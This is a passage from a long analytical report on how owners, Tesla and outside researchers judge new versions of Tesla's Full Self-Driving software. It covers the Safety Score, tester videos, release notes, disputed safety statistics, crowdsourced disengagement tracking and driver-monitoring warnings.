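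More importantly, these figures cover collisions in general, not how well drivers supervised FSD. The first thousand or so high scorers had received the beta about ten days before Kirkhorn spoke. The figures support the idea that the score predicts crashes, as Tesla designed it to, but there appear to be no published data showing that high scorers supervised the beta better than low scorers.

Tesla could have tested whether the Safety Score identified drivers who would supervise the beta well. Once owners with scores of 91, and later owners with any score, had the beta, Tesla could have compared how often high and low scorers received attention warnings, or how late they took over when the software made a mistake. If the results had been similar for both groups, the score would have been a poor way to choose who supervised the software, however well it predicted crashes.

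The other defence of the gate is that it slowed the release. When Senator Richard Blumenthal called the plan a "seeming recipe for disaster" because the testers were untrained, Teslarati replied that the score showed Tesla's extreme caution. A slow release does limit harm, since a bad version reaches fewer cars before anyone notices, but a lottery that admitted 1,000 owners a day would have slowed it just as much. The score only determined which owners got the beta first, and owners with high scores still lacked the training that Blumenthal said was missing.

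Under Tesla's own formula, choosing high scorers meaningfully lowered the expected crash rate in manual driving. A driver with a score of 91 has a predicted collision rate about 59% higher than a driver with 100, and a driver with 80 has a rate 2.3 times that of a driver with 100. Careful manual drivers plausibly also tend to be careful supervisors, and if so, choosing them made the early beta safer.

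The Safety Score also shaped what other owners heard about the beta. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s FSD Safety Score Is Finding Out Who Will Tolerate FSD* (2021) suggested that the software would drive like an overcautious motorist, and that the score was identifying people who would tolerate such driving. The first users were also keen enough to spend weeks avoiding the brake pedal. They may forgive a hesitant left turn that would make another owner switch the system off, so their reports of a new version could easily have been more favorable than an average owner's.

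### Insurance and later versions

Tesla also used the score to price insurance, a use it had in mind from the beginning. In October 2021 it launched insurance in Texas with premiums that depend on the driver's score, and it later extended this to other states. The score suits insurance better than it suits choosing beta testers, because an insurer needs to know who is likely to crash and has little need to know why.

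By version 2.1 of the Safety Score, Tesla had added speeding above 85 mph, late-night driving and driving without a seat belt as factors. In cars with a recent enough computer, it had also stopped counting hard braking when the car detected a yellow light, which addressed one of the owners' main complaints from 2021.

Version 2.2, which started in most of the listed states in April 2025, has seven factors. Tesla dropped forward collision warnings, which could lower a score more than any other factor in the original formula and which owners had often said were false alarms. It also widened the definition of speeding to include going 20% faster than the vehicle in front, if that vehicle is within 100 metres and moving at more than 25 mph.

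A lock-out lowers the score by 7.2 points in version 2.2, up from 4.9 in the original. Version 2.2 also raised the penalty for hard braking, so the increase wasn't specific to lock-outs. Tesla's *Safety Score* describes the current version, 3.0, in which a lock-out lowers the score by 3.4 points.

| Version | Cost of a lock-out | Hard braking that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | 4.9 points | 2.3% |
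| 2.1 | 3.7 points | 1.4% |
| 2.2 | 7.2 points | 1.3% |
| 3.0 | 3.4 points | 0.7% |

Each of these versions has given inattention less weight relative to hard braking. The weights come from collision statistics, so the change may reflect fewer crashes among locked-out drivers relative to hard brakers, rather than less concern at Tesla about inattention.

Version 3.0 also gives owners a combined score, in which every mile on FSD counts as 100. Someone who scores 80 in manual driving gets 90 if they use FSD for half of their miles, and 96 if they use it for four fifths. Lock-outs for inattention still lower the manual part, but they affect the combined score less as the share of miles on FSD rises. At four fifths, even one lock-out every day would take only about 1.4 points off the combined score.

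## What owners see and hear before they drive a new version

Tesla owners who get version 15 in the wider release planned for December 2026 will already have expectations of it before their first drive. They can watch videos of it driving weeks beforehand, because early users were posting them within about a day of the first release. Tesla's release notes list what the company says it has improved, and Musk had been promoting the version since at least April.

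### The first testers and their channels

Drivers have posted FSD videos since the first beta in October 2020. A year later, many videos still came from a core group who had been in the beta from the start, according to InsideEVs' *First-Time Tesla FSD Beta Tester Provides Outstanding Commentary*. Some were professional YouTubers with good cameras and editing, while others were ordinary owners who talked viewers through a drive.

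Tesla picked its beta testers through its Early Access Program, which took no applications. According to Vice's *How Tesla's 'Self-Driving' Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*, the members seemed to be investors, presidents of fan clubs or other public admirers of the company. Rafael Santoni, who ran the channel TesLatino, said Tesla had contacted him, perhaps because he was president of a Tesla club. Most testers also posted referral links, which could earn them benefits such as free charging. Vice was describing testers with public profiles, so those who never posted may have been different. But other owners learned about new versions from the testers who posted.

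Tesla could also take the beta away, and most of the testers who refused to talk to Vice said they were afraid of losing access. Two said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad. Until October 2021, Tesla's confidentiality terms encouraged testers to post fewer videos. All this could distort what viewers saw even if testers were honest. Santoni said he left at least 90% of his testing time unpublished because publishing it would be too much work.

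### The same route on every version

Many testers retried a few favourite hard cases, such as an awkward junction near home, with each release. In September 2021 Galileo Russell drove version 10 five times along a Seattle street with monorail pillars in the middle of the road. He was delighted with the car's progress. On one run, however, it swerved into an unexpected right turn, across a crosswalk and towards several pedestrians, and Russell had to brake and take the wheel.

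Repeating a route with each new version is sensible because the road stays the same, and it can reveal regressions as well as progress. Kim Paquette, a tester in Rhode Island, wrote that version 10 was failing at things the car had previously managed, such as making room for oncoming traffic on narrow streets.

Testers repeat each route only a few times, and the results vary a lot even when the software doesn't change. John Bernal, who ran the channel AI Addict, told WBUR's *First Person* that he might drive 30 or 40 miles without a disengagement, then have 10 or 20 on the same route.

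Suppose a car has an 80% chance of getting through a junction on both the old and the new version, and a tester tries it five times on each. The number of successes will differ between the versions about 68% of the time by chance alone, with the new version equally likely to look better or worse. The tester would need roughly 200 tries on each version to reliably tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one.

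Viewers may also conclude too much from a clip of the car doing something well. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told Vice about a friend who sent him a clip of a Tesla moving over for a motorcycle in San Francisco. The friend inferred that the car must be able to do many other things too. Casner objected that the car doesn't sort the world into human categories such as "motorcycles in traffic", so handling one motorcycle well doesn't mean it has learned to handle them in general.

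Popular test routes may also become unrepresentative. Four former Tesla employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts of FSD making mistakes (republished in Carrier Management, 2026). One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down. Fixing faults that people find is good practice, but it could make a junction that is well known on YouTube improve faster than an equally difficult one that nobody films.

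Experienced testers may also get better results than a newcomer would. InsideEVs thought many regulars had FSD "figured out" and found Michael Lein's video more telling, which showed what he and his passenger said was their first drive with it.

### Smooth drives and viral failures

A smooth drive shows that the car can complete that route, but almost nothing about rare failures. Nedelea wrote that judging Tesla's safety claim would take more than "a drive to Best Buy". If Sawyer Merritt's short first drive with version 15 covered 15 miles, a version that needs a critical intervention every 2,000 miles on average would have a 99.3% chance of finishing it without one, and a version that needs one every 50,000 miles would have a 99.97% chance. Nobody could tell those two versions apart by watching a drive like that.

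Clips of failures are just as selective. Taylor Ogan, who owns a hedge fund, posted a clip on Twitter showing only the swerve towards the pedestrians from Russell's video, and it went viral. Russell then deleted the full video of five runs from his channel, but the clip kept circulating. He told viewers that people took such moments out of context and that he would be more selective in future.

The number of failure clips also depends on how much people use the software. If a new version fails 25 times less often per mile but owners drive 25 times as many miles with it, there will be as many failures to film as before, and a person who judges FSD by the clips in their feed would see no improvement. Old clips also keep circulating. One tester told Vice that people may mistake a months-old video for one of the latest version and never look at the technology again.

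Researchers who use these videos as data face the same limits. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) collected 277 clips of small incidents from YouTube, Twitter and three Chinese platforms, using search terms such as "Tesla", "fail" and "avoid". The researchers left out companies' promotional videos and many clips in which the automation worked normally. This selection makes sense for a study of how drivers respond when something goes wrong, but it can't show how often that happens.

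Still, critics had good reason to rely on the videos, because in 2021 Tesla published no data on how the beta performed. David Zipper, then a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Vice that the videos were among the best evidence available and asked how else people could raise the alarm.

In Consumer Reports' *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, several outside experts judged version 9 from owners' videos before the magazine's own car had received it. In one AI Addict video, the car scraped a bush, took the wrong lane after a turn and headed straight for a parked car. Missy Cummings said that it was hard to identify the exact problem from video, but that the car was clearly having trouble detecting or classifying objects.

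A clip of a failure is probably more useful than a clip of a smooth drive to a driver about to supervise a new version. It doesn't show how common the failure is, but if it comes from the same version, it shows the driver something specific to watch for.

### John Bernal and AI Addict

Bernal made his videos while he worked for Tesla. He joined in August 2020 to label data and later became a test operator for driver assistance systems, according to Teslarati's *Tesla terminates employee and FSD Beta tester who shared drives on YouTube*. He filmed the beta outside work in his own Model 3, often in difficult city traffic.

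According to Techdirt's *Tesla Fires Employee For Posting Critical Footage To YouTube*, Bernal posted a video on 4 February 2022 of his Tesla hitting a bollard beside a bike lane in San Jose. Tesla dismissed him the following week. Bernal says managers told him that he had broken company policy and that his channel was a "conflict of interest", but gave him nothing in writing. He also says a manager had earlier tried to talk him out of posting anything negative about the beta. After dismissing him, Tesla removed the beta from his car, citing "recent driving data", although Bernal says he had no safety strikes.

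Tesla's side of the story comes largely from Bernal. The company had closed its press department, so The Drive could not get its version for *Tesla Fires Autopilot Employee Who Posted FSD Beta Collision to YouTube*. A conflict of interest is plausible, since Bernal was publicly reviewing a product that his employer paid him to test. Teslarati noted that his channel did not prominently disclose his job, though he had mentioned it in a comment. Bernal responded that his colleagues knew about the channel and that he showed only software Tesla had already released to customers.

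Tesla's social media policy, which CNBC obtained, did not directly mention criticism of the company's products. CNBC found that more than 83% of Bernal's videos were not critical of the beta. The timing suggests that the bollard video played a part in his dismissal, but does not prove it. Tesla had tolerated the channel for about a year, including a video in which version 9 made several mistakes in San Francisco.

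Other video makers could reasonably have taken the case as a warning, especially those who also depended on Tesla for a job or access. But Tesla had lost much of its control over what people saw. More than 50,000 cars had the beta by then, and Bernal kept filming in cars other owners lent him.

### What release notes lead drivers to expect

Tesla owners can read the release notes before they get to the car because, Teslarati reported, Tesla added them to its phone app in version 4.15.0. In Dikmen's survey of early Autopilot owners, release notes were the most common source of information about an update.

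Much of the wording in release notes describes engineering. According to the July 2024 notes for version 12.4.3, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.15.15* (2024), a neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. The same notes included an instruction to drivers to use additional caution and remain attentive. Readers could easily have taken the change as a promise of better driving and missed that it was also a reason for the caution.

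Some owners explain the release notes to each other in layman's terms, as in *Tesla Release notes*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum. One note covered there announces a 20% improvement in "VRU precision", where VRU means vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. In machine learning, precision is the share of a system's detections that are correct, so better precision means fewer false alarms. The share of real pedestrians that the system detects is a separate measure called recall. A driver who reads the note as "20% better at not missing pedestrians" has misunderstood it and could dangerously overestimate the system's ability to detect them.

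Release notes can also repeat improvements announced earlier. Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026) reproduces the notes for version 14.3.1, released on 14 April, and Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) reproduces the notes for version 14.3.8, released on 26 August. The first five items are identical, including a 20% faster reaction time. An owner updating from 14.3.7 to 14.3.8 might therefore expect the car to react faster than before, although Tesla had announced the same improvement four months earlier.

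According to both sets of notes, Tesla had also "mitigated" minor tailgating. Drivers learn from this that the car used to follow too closely, but not how often it still does.

### The 25-fold claim

Musk sometimes tries to lower expectations of a new version, but more often he raises them. When version 9 came out, he warned of unknown issues and told owners to "please be paranoid". On 9 April 2026, he wrote that version 15 would "far exceed human levels of safety", even without supervision. Teslarati's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says next FSD release is the one* (2026) observed that he had repeatedly presented the next major version as the breakthrough, then moved on to the one after it. Version 15 arrived seven months after his post, and Tesla still required customers to supervise it.

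According to Faisal, Tesla says that its new vision encoder, the part that interprets camera images, improves the critical intervention rate by 25 times. The wording of this claim varies between accounts. Faisal also describes it as a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations, and Nedelea at one point describes it as being 25 times safer.

A 25-fold drop in the intervention rate does not necessarily make a car 25 times safer. The rate depends on the driver as well as the car, because the driver decides when to intervene. If owners trust version 15 more and wait longer before taking over, they will intervene less often even if the car makes the same mistakes. A crash rate is closer to what most people mean by "safer", but it could improve by much more or much less than 25 times.

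Tesla has not published the earlier rate, the data or the driving conditions behind the figure. Owners also can't tell whether Tesla compared version 15 with the first release of version 14 or with the much later 14.3.8.

Even a correct average could mislead an individual driver. Suppose the old version needed 100 critical interventions per million miles, 96 at junctions and 4 on narrow country roads. If the new version fixed every problem at junctions and none on country roads, the total would fall to 4, a 25-fold improvement, but a driver who had trouble only on country roads would get no benefit.

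Tesla can be more precise when it needs to persuade a regulator. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European approval, defines its statistical measures and compares FSD with named groups, such as manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It also reports more than 230,000 tests of particular road features on fixed routes in six cities, with no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. As on YouTube, fixed routes show less about roads outside the test, but readers can at least see what Tesla measured.

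In January 2025, Musk also praised crowdsourced data from owners in which highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 between versions (Fortune, 2025).

### What the data labellers saw

In May 2026, Reuters journalists Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy published interviews with a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who had annotated video from customers' cars to train FSD. Seven of the nine labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. Former staff described clips, which Reuters did not see, of cars failing to pull over for emergency vehicles, hitting animals without braking and nearly hitting children.

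The labellers knew a great deal about how FSD fails, but they could not easily judge how often it does, because they saw only the clips that Tesla assigned to them and much of their work was about mistakes. Their distrust therefore has some of the same bias as an opinion based on viral videos.

Their account of updates is harder to dismiss. Two of them said that, as Tesla prepared to launch robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, each update improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. Screens in their Utah office showed the miles between interventions, which one labeller said went "up and down like the stock market". Their account fits what Paquette had reported about version 10 four years earlier, but it does not show whether the same was true of the later versions 14 and 15.

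The labellers also said that for weeks before Tesla unveiled the Cybercab at a film studio in October 2024, staff drove the route every night from 6 p.m. until dawn, and labellers spent hundreds of hours annotating kerbs and road markings in the footage. A smooth demonstration after that much preparation is weak evidence of how FSD would perform on an unfamiliar street.

### Tesla's safety statistics

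In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November Musk showed shareholders a chart with a claimed 85% reduction in crashes. He also told them that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while FSD drove, and might allow it within a month or two. Six months later Tesla had not allowed it.

Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method behind these figures, and ten called the result misleading marketing. The investigation, republished by Carrier Management, describes several mismatches between the groups Tesla compared.

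| | Teslas using FSD | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | Airbags deployed | A vehicle was towed away |
| Average age of vehicles | 4.1 years (all Teslas) | 12.8 years |
| Roads | Mostly highways | All roads |

The first mismatch matters most, because many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deployed. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, recalculated the original claim by counting only crashes with airbag deployments on both sides of the comparison. FSD's advantage fell from about ten times to about three. Benedetti added that this still didn't show FSD was three times safer, because the other problems remained. Tesla's data also came from cars with a human supervisor, who could switch the system off whenever the driving got difficult.

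Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions, but it explains on its website that it chose the federal tow-away data because those crashes are closest in severity to the ones it counts. Another federal database consists mostly of minor collisions, and a third covers only deaths. This is a fair reason to choose the tow-away database, but it does not explain why Tesla used all the crashes in it when the database identifies those in which airbags deployed.

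Tesla also argues that the best comparison is between Teslas on FSD and Teslas driven manually, and that this shows a clear benefit. Comparing Teslas with each other removes most of the problem of older cars, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. If a driver switches it off before a chaotic junction and crashes there more than five seconds later, the crash counts against manual driving.

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), relies heavily on the Reuters investigation, so it does not independently confirm the investigation's findings. The senators also noted that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's automated count may miss some of the worst crashes.

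The senators gave NHTSA until 6 July to answer five questions, including whether it had ever evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer. They warned that misleading statistics can encourage drivers to rely on FSD too much. They offered no evidence that this had happened, but the risk is plausible, particularly just after an update.

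## Crowdsourced tracking of each version

Tesla does not publish how far FSD drives between critical disengagements, so some owners record it themselves. They send their logs to the FSD Community Tracker, a website that compares each version of FSD with earlier ones. An owner wondering how much to trust a new version can look up its average distance between critical disengagements there. That average depends on the software, but also on who is driving, where they drive and how much they already trust the car.

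### How owners log their drives

Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest beta testers, developed the tracker with help from a Canadian Tesla driver and now hosts it. According to *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), drivers record problems on the car's touchscreen as they happen, and the car stores the log until they can upload it. The top contributors get weekly recognition, which makes logging something of a friendly competition.

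On the tracker, a disengagement means the driver had to steer, brake or accelerate because the car was doing something wrong or unsafe. Accelerating counts only if the car brakes heavily for no good reason and the driver has to avoid a rear-end collision. A light tap on the accelerator to hurry the car along is only an "intervention", as is using the turn signal or the scroll wheel.

Disengagements are critical if safety was at stake, for example because the car was about to hit something, run a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. They are non-critical if the car chose the wrong lane, was discourteous or had trouble merging. Some cases could fit either category. If the car merges so late that someone else has to brake, one owner may log a merging issue and another an unsafe action.

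The tracker's two main measures are:

miles per critical disengagement = miles driven ÷ number of critical disengagements

share of drives without one = drives with no critical disengagement ÷ all drives

The share of drives with a critical disengagement is closely related to the average distance between critical disengagements. If drives average 18 miles and 1% of them contain a critical disengagement, there is one about every 1,800 miles.

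The tracker also estimates how many issues Tesla has fixed, by checking whether owners report the same type of disengagement again within 110 metres of the same place. A driver who uses that stretch of road may find this more useful than a national average, although a place could look fixed because no tester has returned to it. An estimate of places that have become worse would help drivers more after an update, but the tracker's definitions do not include one.

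### The apparent collapse in version 14

In October 2025, the tracker's average for version 14.1 rose to about twenty times that of version 13. Tesla then released 14.2, and the average fell by more than 80%. A financial analyst wrote on X that FSD's safety figures had collapsed.

In June 2026 a blogger extracted the data behind the tracker's charts, including records for 387 testers, and tried to explain the fall. The table uses the blogger's published figures. The percentages exclude testers who had logged less than 50 miles, and the mileage figures appear to exclude them too.

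| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles only | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

The blogger describes the peak as 9,300 city miles, but in the chart data this figure covers all roads. By June the average for version 14 as a whole was about 1,950 miles.

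The blogger considered inexperienced new users, worse software and too little data as explanations, and mainly blamed the last, noting that the share of drives without a critical disengagement had barely moved, from 99.8% on 14.1 to 98.9% on 14.2. That comparison is misleading because the share of drives with a critical disengagement rose more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.1%, as the fall in miles would predict.

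Version 14.1 went only to early-access owners, while Tesla released 14.2 with a free 30-day trial for newer cars across North America. People trying FSD for the first time might take over more often, which would lower the average even if the software were the same. The blogger tested this by comparing all testers with those who had logged at least 50 miles. The shares for 14.2 and 14.3 were the same in both groups, which is some evidence against this explanation, but someone on a free trial could log 50 miles within a few days of commuting.

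The filter did matter for 14.1. With every tester included, 0.6% of drives had a critical disengagement, three times the filtered figure. If those drives were about as long as the others, the peak would have been only about 3,000 miles, which means that much of the collapse depended on excluding people who had driven very little.

To check whether the software had become worse, the blogger then looked for testers with usable data on both version 13 and version 14, and found 17. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by a mean of 1.6 percentage points and a median of 0.6, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least 12 of 17 would improve by chance about 7% of the time.

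This comparison suggests that version 14 was no worse than version 13, but it can't show whether 14.2 was worse than 14.1, and the fall happened between those two releases. The 17 testers are also unrepresentative. The database had no usable value for 76% of tester records on version 14, and the blogger took a blank to mean that the tester had no critical disengagements. If so, the comparison leaves out everyone with a clean record on either version. That interpretation is uncertain, because a tester with a clean record should have a share of 100%, not a blank.

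An average based on very few events can be far from the true rate. Suppose the testers of 14.1 drove 9,300 miles and had one critical disengagement. The 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true figure in 95% of such samples, would run from about 1,700 to 370,000 miles per event. Versions 14.2 and 14.3 ended up near the bottom of that range, so one lucky stretch could have produced the peak without any change in the software.

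If the average had instead come from five events in about 46,000 miles, the interval would run from about 4,000 to 28,500 miles, and luck alone would not explain the later figures well. The blogger did not report the number of events. The chart's error bars don't help, because they run only from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, and that precision would have required about 21,000 critical disengagements over nearly 200 million miles.

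An earlier figure for the same release makes the peak even harder to explain. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported in October 2025 that version 14 was averaging about 732 miles between critical disengagements after just over 4,000 miles of data, which implies five or six of them. If the tracker still counted them all, testers would have needed to drive roughly 50,000 miles in total, without another one, to raise the average to 9,263. The two figures may instead reflect different filters.

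Too little data is therefore a plausible explanation for the peak, but the analysis does not prove it. The evidence that version 14 improved on version 13 is stronger, since cars running 14.2 and 14.3 drove about four times as far between critical disengagements as cars running 13.2.

An owner who expected the peak figure to hold in 14.2 would have been badly misled. For someone driving 1,000 miles a month, 9,263 miles between critical disengagements means one about every nine months, while 1,642 miles means one about every seven weeks.

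### The regression in 14.3.2

The clearest sign of a regression in the tracker data is in less serious problems. Between versions 14.2 and 14.3, the share of drives with any disengagement roughly doubled, from 16.9% to 35.5%, while the share with a critical disengagement hardly changed. The blogger traced the increase to one release, 14.3.2, which owners had criticized for phantom braking and navigation mistakes. Experienced testers also had more disengagements, so newcomers probably did not cause the increase. Results were already better in the next release, 14.3.3.

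The blogger blamed Tesla's rewrite of the compiler, the software that prepares the neural network to run on the car's computer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rewrite came with the first release of 14.3 in April. The rewrite may have interacted with something new in 14.3.2, or the cause may be something else.

Changes in drivers' behaviour may also explain some of the difference. According to the blogger, 14.3.2 added a structured way to log the reason for a disengagement, which could have prompted owners to record problems they would previously have ignored. 14.3.3 began showing owners statistics on their driving without interventions, including a streak counter, according to Basenor's *FSD V14.3.3 Now Tracks Your Intervention-Free Driving Stats*. A driver with a long streak has a small reason to let a doubtful manoeuvre continue, much as owners chasing a high Safety Score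 had a reason not to brake. If enough drivers did this, 14.3.3 would appear to have recovered more than it had.

Still, a doubling is large, and it matches what owners were reporting. It also shows the need for more than one measure. Someone who looked only at miles per critical disengagement would have thought 14.3 was slightly better than 14.2, and would have been surprised by how often they had to take over.

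### How trust affects the count

The tracker's figures, like the rate behind Tesla's 25-fold claim, depend partly on when drivers choose to take over.

Suppose that in 10,000 miles the car makes 10 dangerous mistakes, and another 30 times it seems about to make one but would have coped. A wary driver takes over all 40 times and logs a critical disengagement every 250 miles. A more trusting driver waits, takes over only for the 10 real mistakes, and logs one every 1,000 miles. The second driver's figure is four times better, even though the software is identical.

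Now suppose a third driver trusts the car so much that they miss 2 of the 10 mistakes, but by luck nobody is in the way. This driver logs 8 critical disengagements, or one every 1,250 miles, which is the best figure even though they were the least attentive driver.

Trust can also change while a version is in use. Many drivers are careful with a new release at first, and some drivers interviewed at Delft used one only briefly to find its limits. As drivers relax, they take over less often, so the version's average can rise for weeks even though the software hasn't changed. Other owners may then see the higher average and relax too.

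Conversely, drivers may take over earlier after a widely shared video of a bad failure, and the figure would get worse even though the car drives no differently. The tracker can't separate changes in trust from changes in the car's driving, because it doesn't record what the car would have done if the driver had waited. An average could still reveal a large improvement, since trust alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold change across a group of testers. It is much less useful for deciding whether one point release is 20% better than another.

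### Who contributes and where they drive

Owners choose whether to contribute, and those who log every problem on a touchscreen are unlikely to be typical. Enthusiasts may forgive mistakes because they want the software to look good, or they may notice faults that a casual driver would miss, and it is unclear which tendency is stronger. People who have given up on FSD don't contribute data.

A few people can also heavily influence the main measure because it adds up everyone's miles. One owner who logs 5,000 easy highway miles counts as much as 50 people who each log 100 miles in town. The weekly recognition for top contributors encourages long logs, though it may also help keep people reporting.

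The distance between critical disengagements depends heavily on which roads people drive. In the data that the blogger extracted, version 14 went 2,524 miles between them in Texas, 345 in California and 80 in Oregon. Some of these figures may be based on few miles, but they show how the mix of drivers could change the average for the same software. If half of the miles came from Texas and half from California, the combined figure would be about 607 miles. If Texas supplied 80% and California the rest, it would be about 1,115.

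Drivers who turn FSD off before difficult junctions also raise the average. If an update gives them the confidence to leave it on, the average may fall because they are using it on harder roads.

The tracker's monthly figures can change a lot between major releases. In June 2025, 5.1% of drives had a critical disengagement. The share rose to 10.5% in July and 11.4% in August, then fell to 5.0% in September. Tesla released no major new version in those months. Smaller updates may have contributed, but a change in who logged drives, or where, could also double the figure.

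### How Musk used the tracker's figures

Musk commented on the tracker's data in the summer of 2024. Electrek reported that he was then talking about version 12.5 doubling the miles between interventions, a month after predicting a five- to tenfold increase for version 12.4. In later data, version 12.5 averaged 183 miles between critical disengagements, down from 228 for version 12.3, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk misrepresents data that shows Tesla is still years away*.

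In January 2025, Musk praised the rise from 85 to 724 highway miles between versions 12.5 and 13.2 on the tracker's chart, writing that "this is what exponential improvement looks like". *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) listed several problems with this claim. Highways are usually easier than city streets, where Martinez's figures had risen only from 21 miles to 40. The newer software also ran only on cars with the newer computer.

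Most importantly, the average for 12.5 included releases from before Tesla moved highway driving to an end-to-end neural network. Electrek calculated that the version 12 releases after that change already averaged 393 miles on highways. Compared with those releases, version 13 was less than twice as good, not eight and a half times as good. Electrek therefore thought Musk was presenting one long-delayed change as a trend. It added in a later article, *Tesla Full Self-Driving is stagnating after Elon said it is going exponential*, that he would have needed another data point to show exponential growth.

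The sample was also small. Testers had logged a little over 8,000 miles on version 13 on all roads, so the highway average came from at most about 11 critical disengagements. Eleven events in 8,000 miles give a 95% interval of about 400 to 1,460 miles per critical disengagement, and the lower end is hardly better than the later releases of version 12. A month later the data had nearly doubled and the highway average had fallen to 624 miles, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk-approved Tesla Full Self-Driving dataset doubled*.

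The average for all roads was much steadier. Electrek reported 493 miles in January, 489 in February and 495 in March, by which time testers had logged more than 33,000 miles. The interval around that average had narrowed from roughly 310–870 miles to 390–640. The March average was about 2.7 times the 183 miles for version 12.5, which was a good improvement but less than the five to six times Tesla had promised.

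Not every release matched that fairly stable average. According to Electrek, in July 2025 Hetzner put 13.2.9, then the latest release, at about 340 miles, while the other 13.2 releases averaged more than 500 over the year. An owner who installed 13.2.9 with the earlier average in mind may have expected too much.

Both Hetzner and Electrek suggested that Musk's use of the tracker meant its figures broadly matched Tesla's own. That is possible, but the chart Musk shared made the company look good, and he could have shared it without checking it against internal data. Martinez himself told Hetzner that the software had "come a long way" but still ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road too often.

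### Tests with professional drivers

Professional testers could avoid some of the tracker's problems. A testing company such as AMCI can have the same trained drivers take the same roads with each version and follow a written rule for when to take over. The drivers' trust would still affect the results, but it should vary less than among hundreds of volunteers. However, professional testers would cover fewer miles. If a version needs a critical intervention every 2,000 miles on average, a 1,000-mile test has about a 61% chance of seeing none. Such a test is better suited to finding frequent faults or comparing how two versions handle a particular roundabout.

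California has a larger source of professional data. Companies that test autonomous vehicles there report how often a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. Their vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The companies' reports cover permitted test vehicles, not customers driving with a Level 2 system.

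Hetzner compared the 724 highway miles in Musk's chart with the 17,311 miles between interventions that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recorded in 2023. The gap is large enough to be informative, but it isn't a fair measure of how much better one system is, because the two figures came from different kinds of drivers, different roads and different rules for what to count.

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla reports that its own test drivers covered more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in eight countries, with no collisions caused by how FSD performed. That is a far larger sample than most of the tracker's, but collisions are much rarer than critical disengagements. The true collision rate could still be as high as one in about 265,000 miles, at 95% confidence. The test drivers could also step in before a mistake became a crash, so the result describes FSD and its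 supervisors together.

### What the tracker could show about version 15

No tracker figures for version 15 appear to have been published by 6 December 2026, about two weeks after the first customers received it. Tesla's claimed 25-fold improvement has therefore not yet been independently checked. Electrek's estimate of 50,000 miles between critical interventions, which Faisal cites, is about 25 times the tracker's June average for version 14. But Tesla may have used a different baseline or counted interventions differently.

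Owners could find out fairly soon whether version 15 is better than version 14. If testers drove version 15 for 6,000 miles without a critical disengagement, that would be good evidence that it averages more than 2,000 miles between critical disengagements, assuming they supervised it as closely as before. Owners logged about 11,000 miles a month on version 13 in early 2025, and at that rate 6,000 miles would take less than three weeks.

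Confirming the full claim would take much longer, because testers would need to drive about 150,000 miles without a critical disengagement to show with 95% confidence that the true average is at least 50,000 miles between them. At 11,000 miles a month, that would take nearly 14 months, slightly longer than the gap between the first releases of versions 14 and 15. One critical disengagement would raise the requirement to about 237,000 miles. More contributors would shorten the wait, but Tesla would probably replace the first release of version 15 long before testers had driven enough miles, and the tracker would have to combine data from several releases that may not drive alike.

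## Updates that change how the car monitors the driver

Comparing two versions of FSD by their disengagements only works if drivers supervise both equally closely. They may not, because the same update can change both how the car drives and how Tesla's software monitors the driver. For example, it can change how the car turns left and how long the driver can look away before the car warns them.

### Warnings, strikes and suspensions

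Teslas monitor the driver with a sensor in the steering column and a cabin camera. The sensor measures torque, the small turning force of a hand on the wheel, which is a rough guide to attention. It may trigger a warning for a driver who is watching the road with both hands resting on the wheel but not turning it, and miss one who is gripping the wheel and daydreaming. The camera faces the driver and is a better guide because it detects roughly where the driver is looking, though it can't detect what the driver is thinking about.

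If the car detects no response, its warnings escalate. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the stages in 2020 Model 3s running Autopilot:

1. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appears with a written instruction and a flashing blue light, but no sound.
2. The hands turn red, the light flashes faster and the car sounds one short tone.
3. The car sounds two short tones.
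4. A large red icon fills the centre of the display and a continuous tone sounds. The car slows down, and the driver cannot use Autopilot again on that trip.

The first stage usually lasted no more than about 15 seconds, but the car sometimes skipped stages. In three cases it went straight from the silent icon to the last stage.

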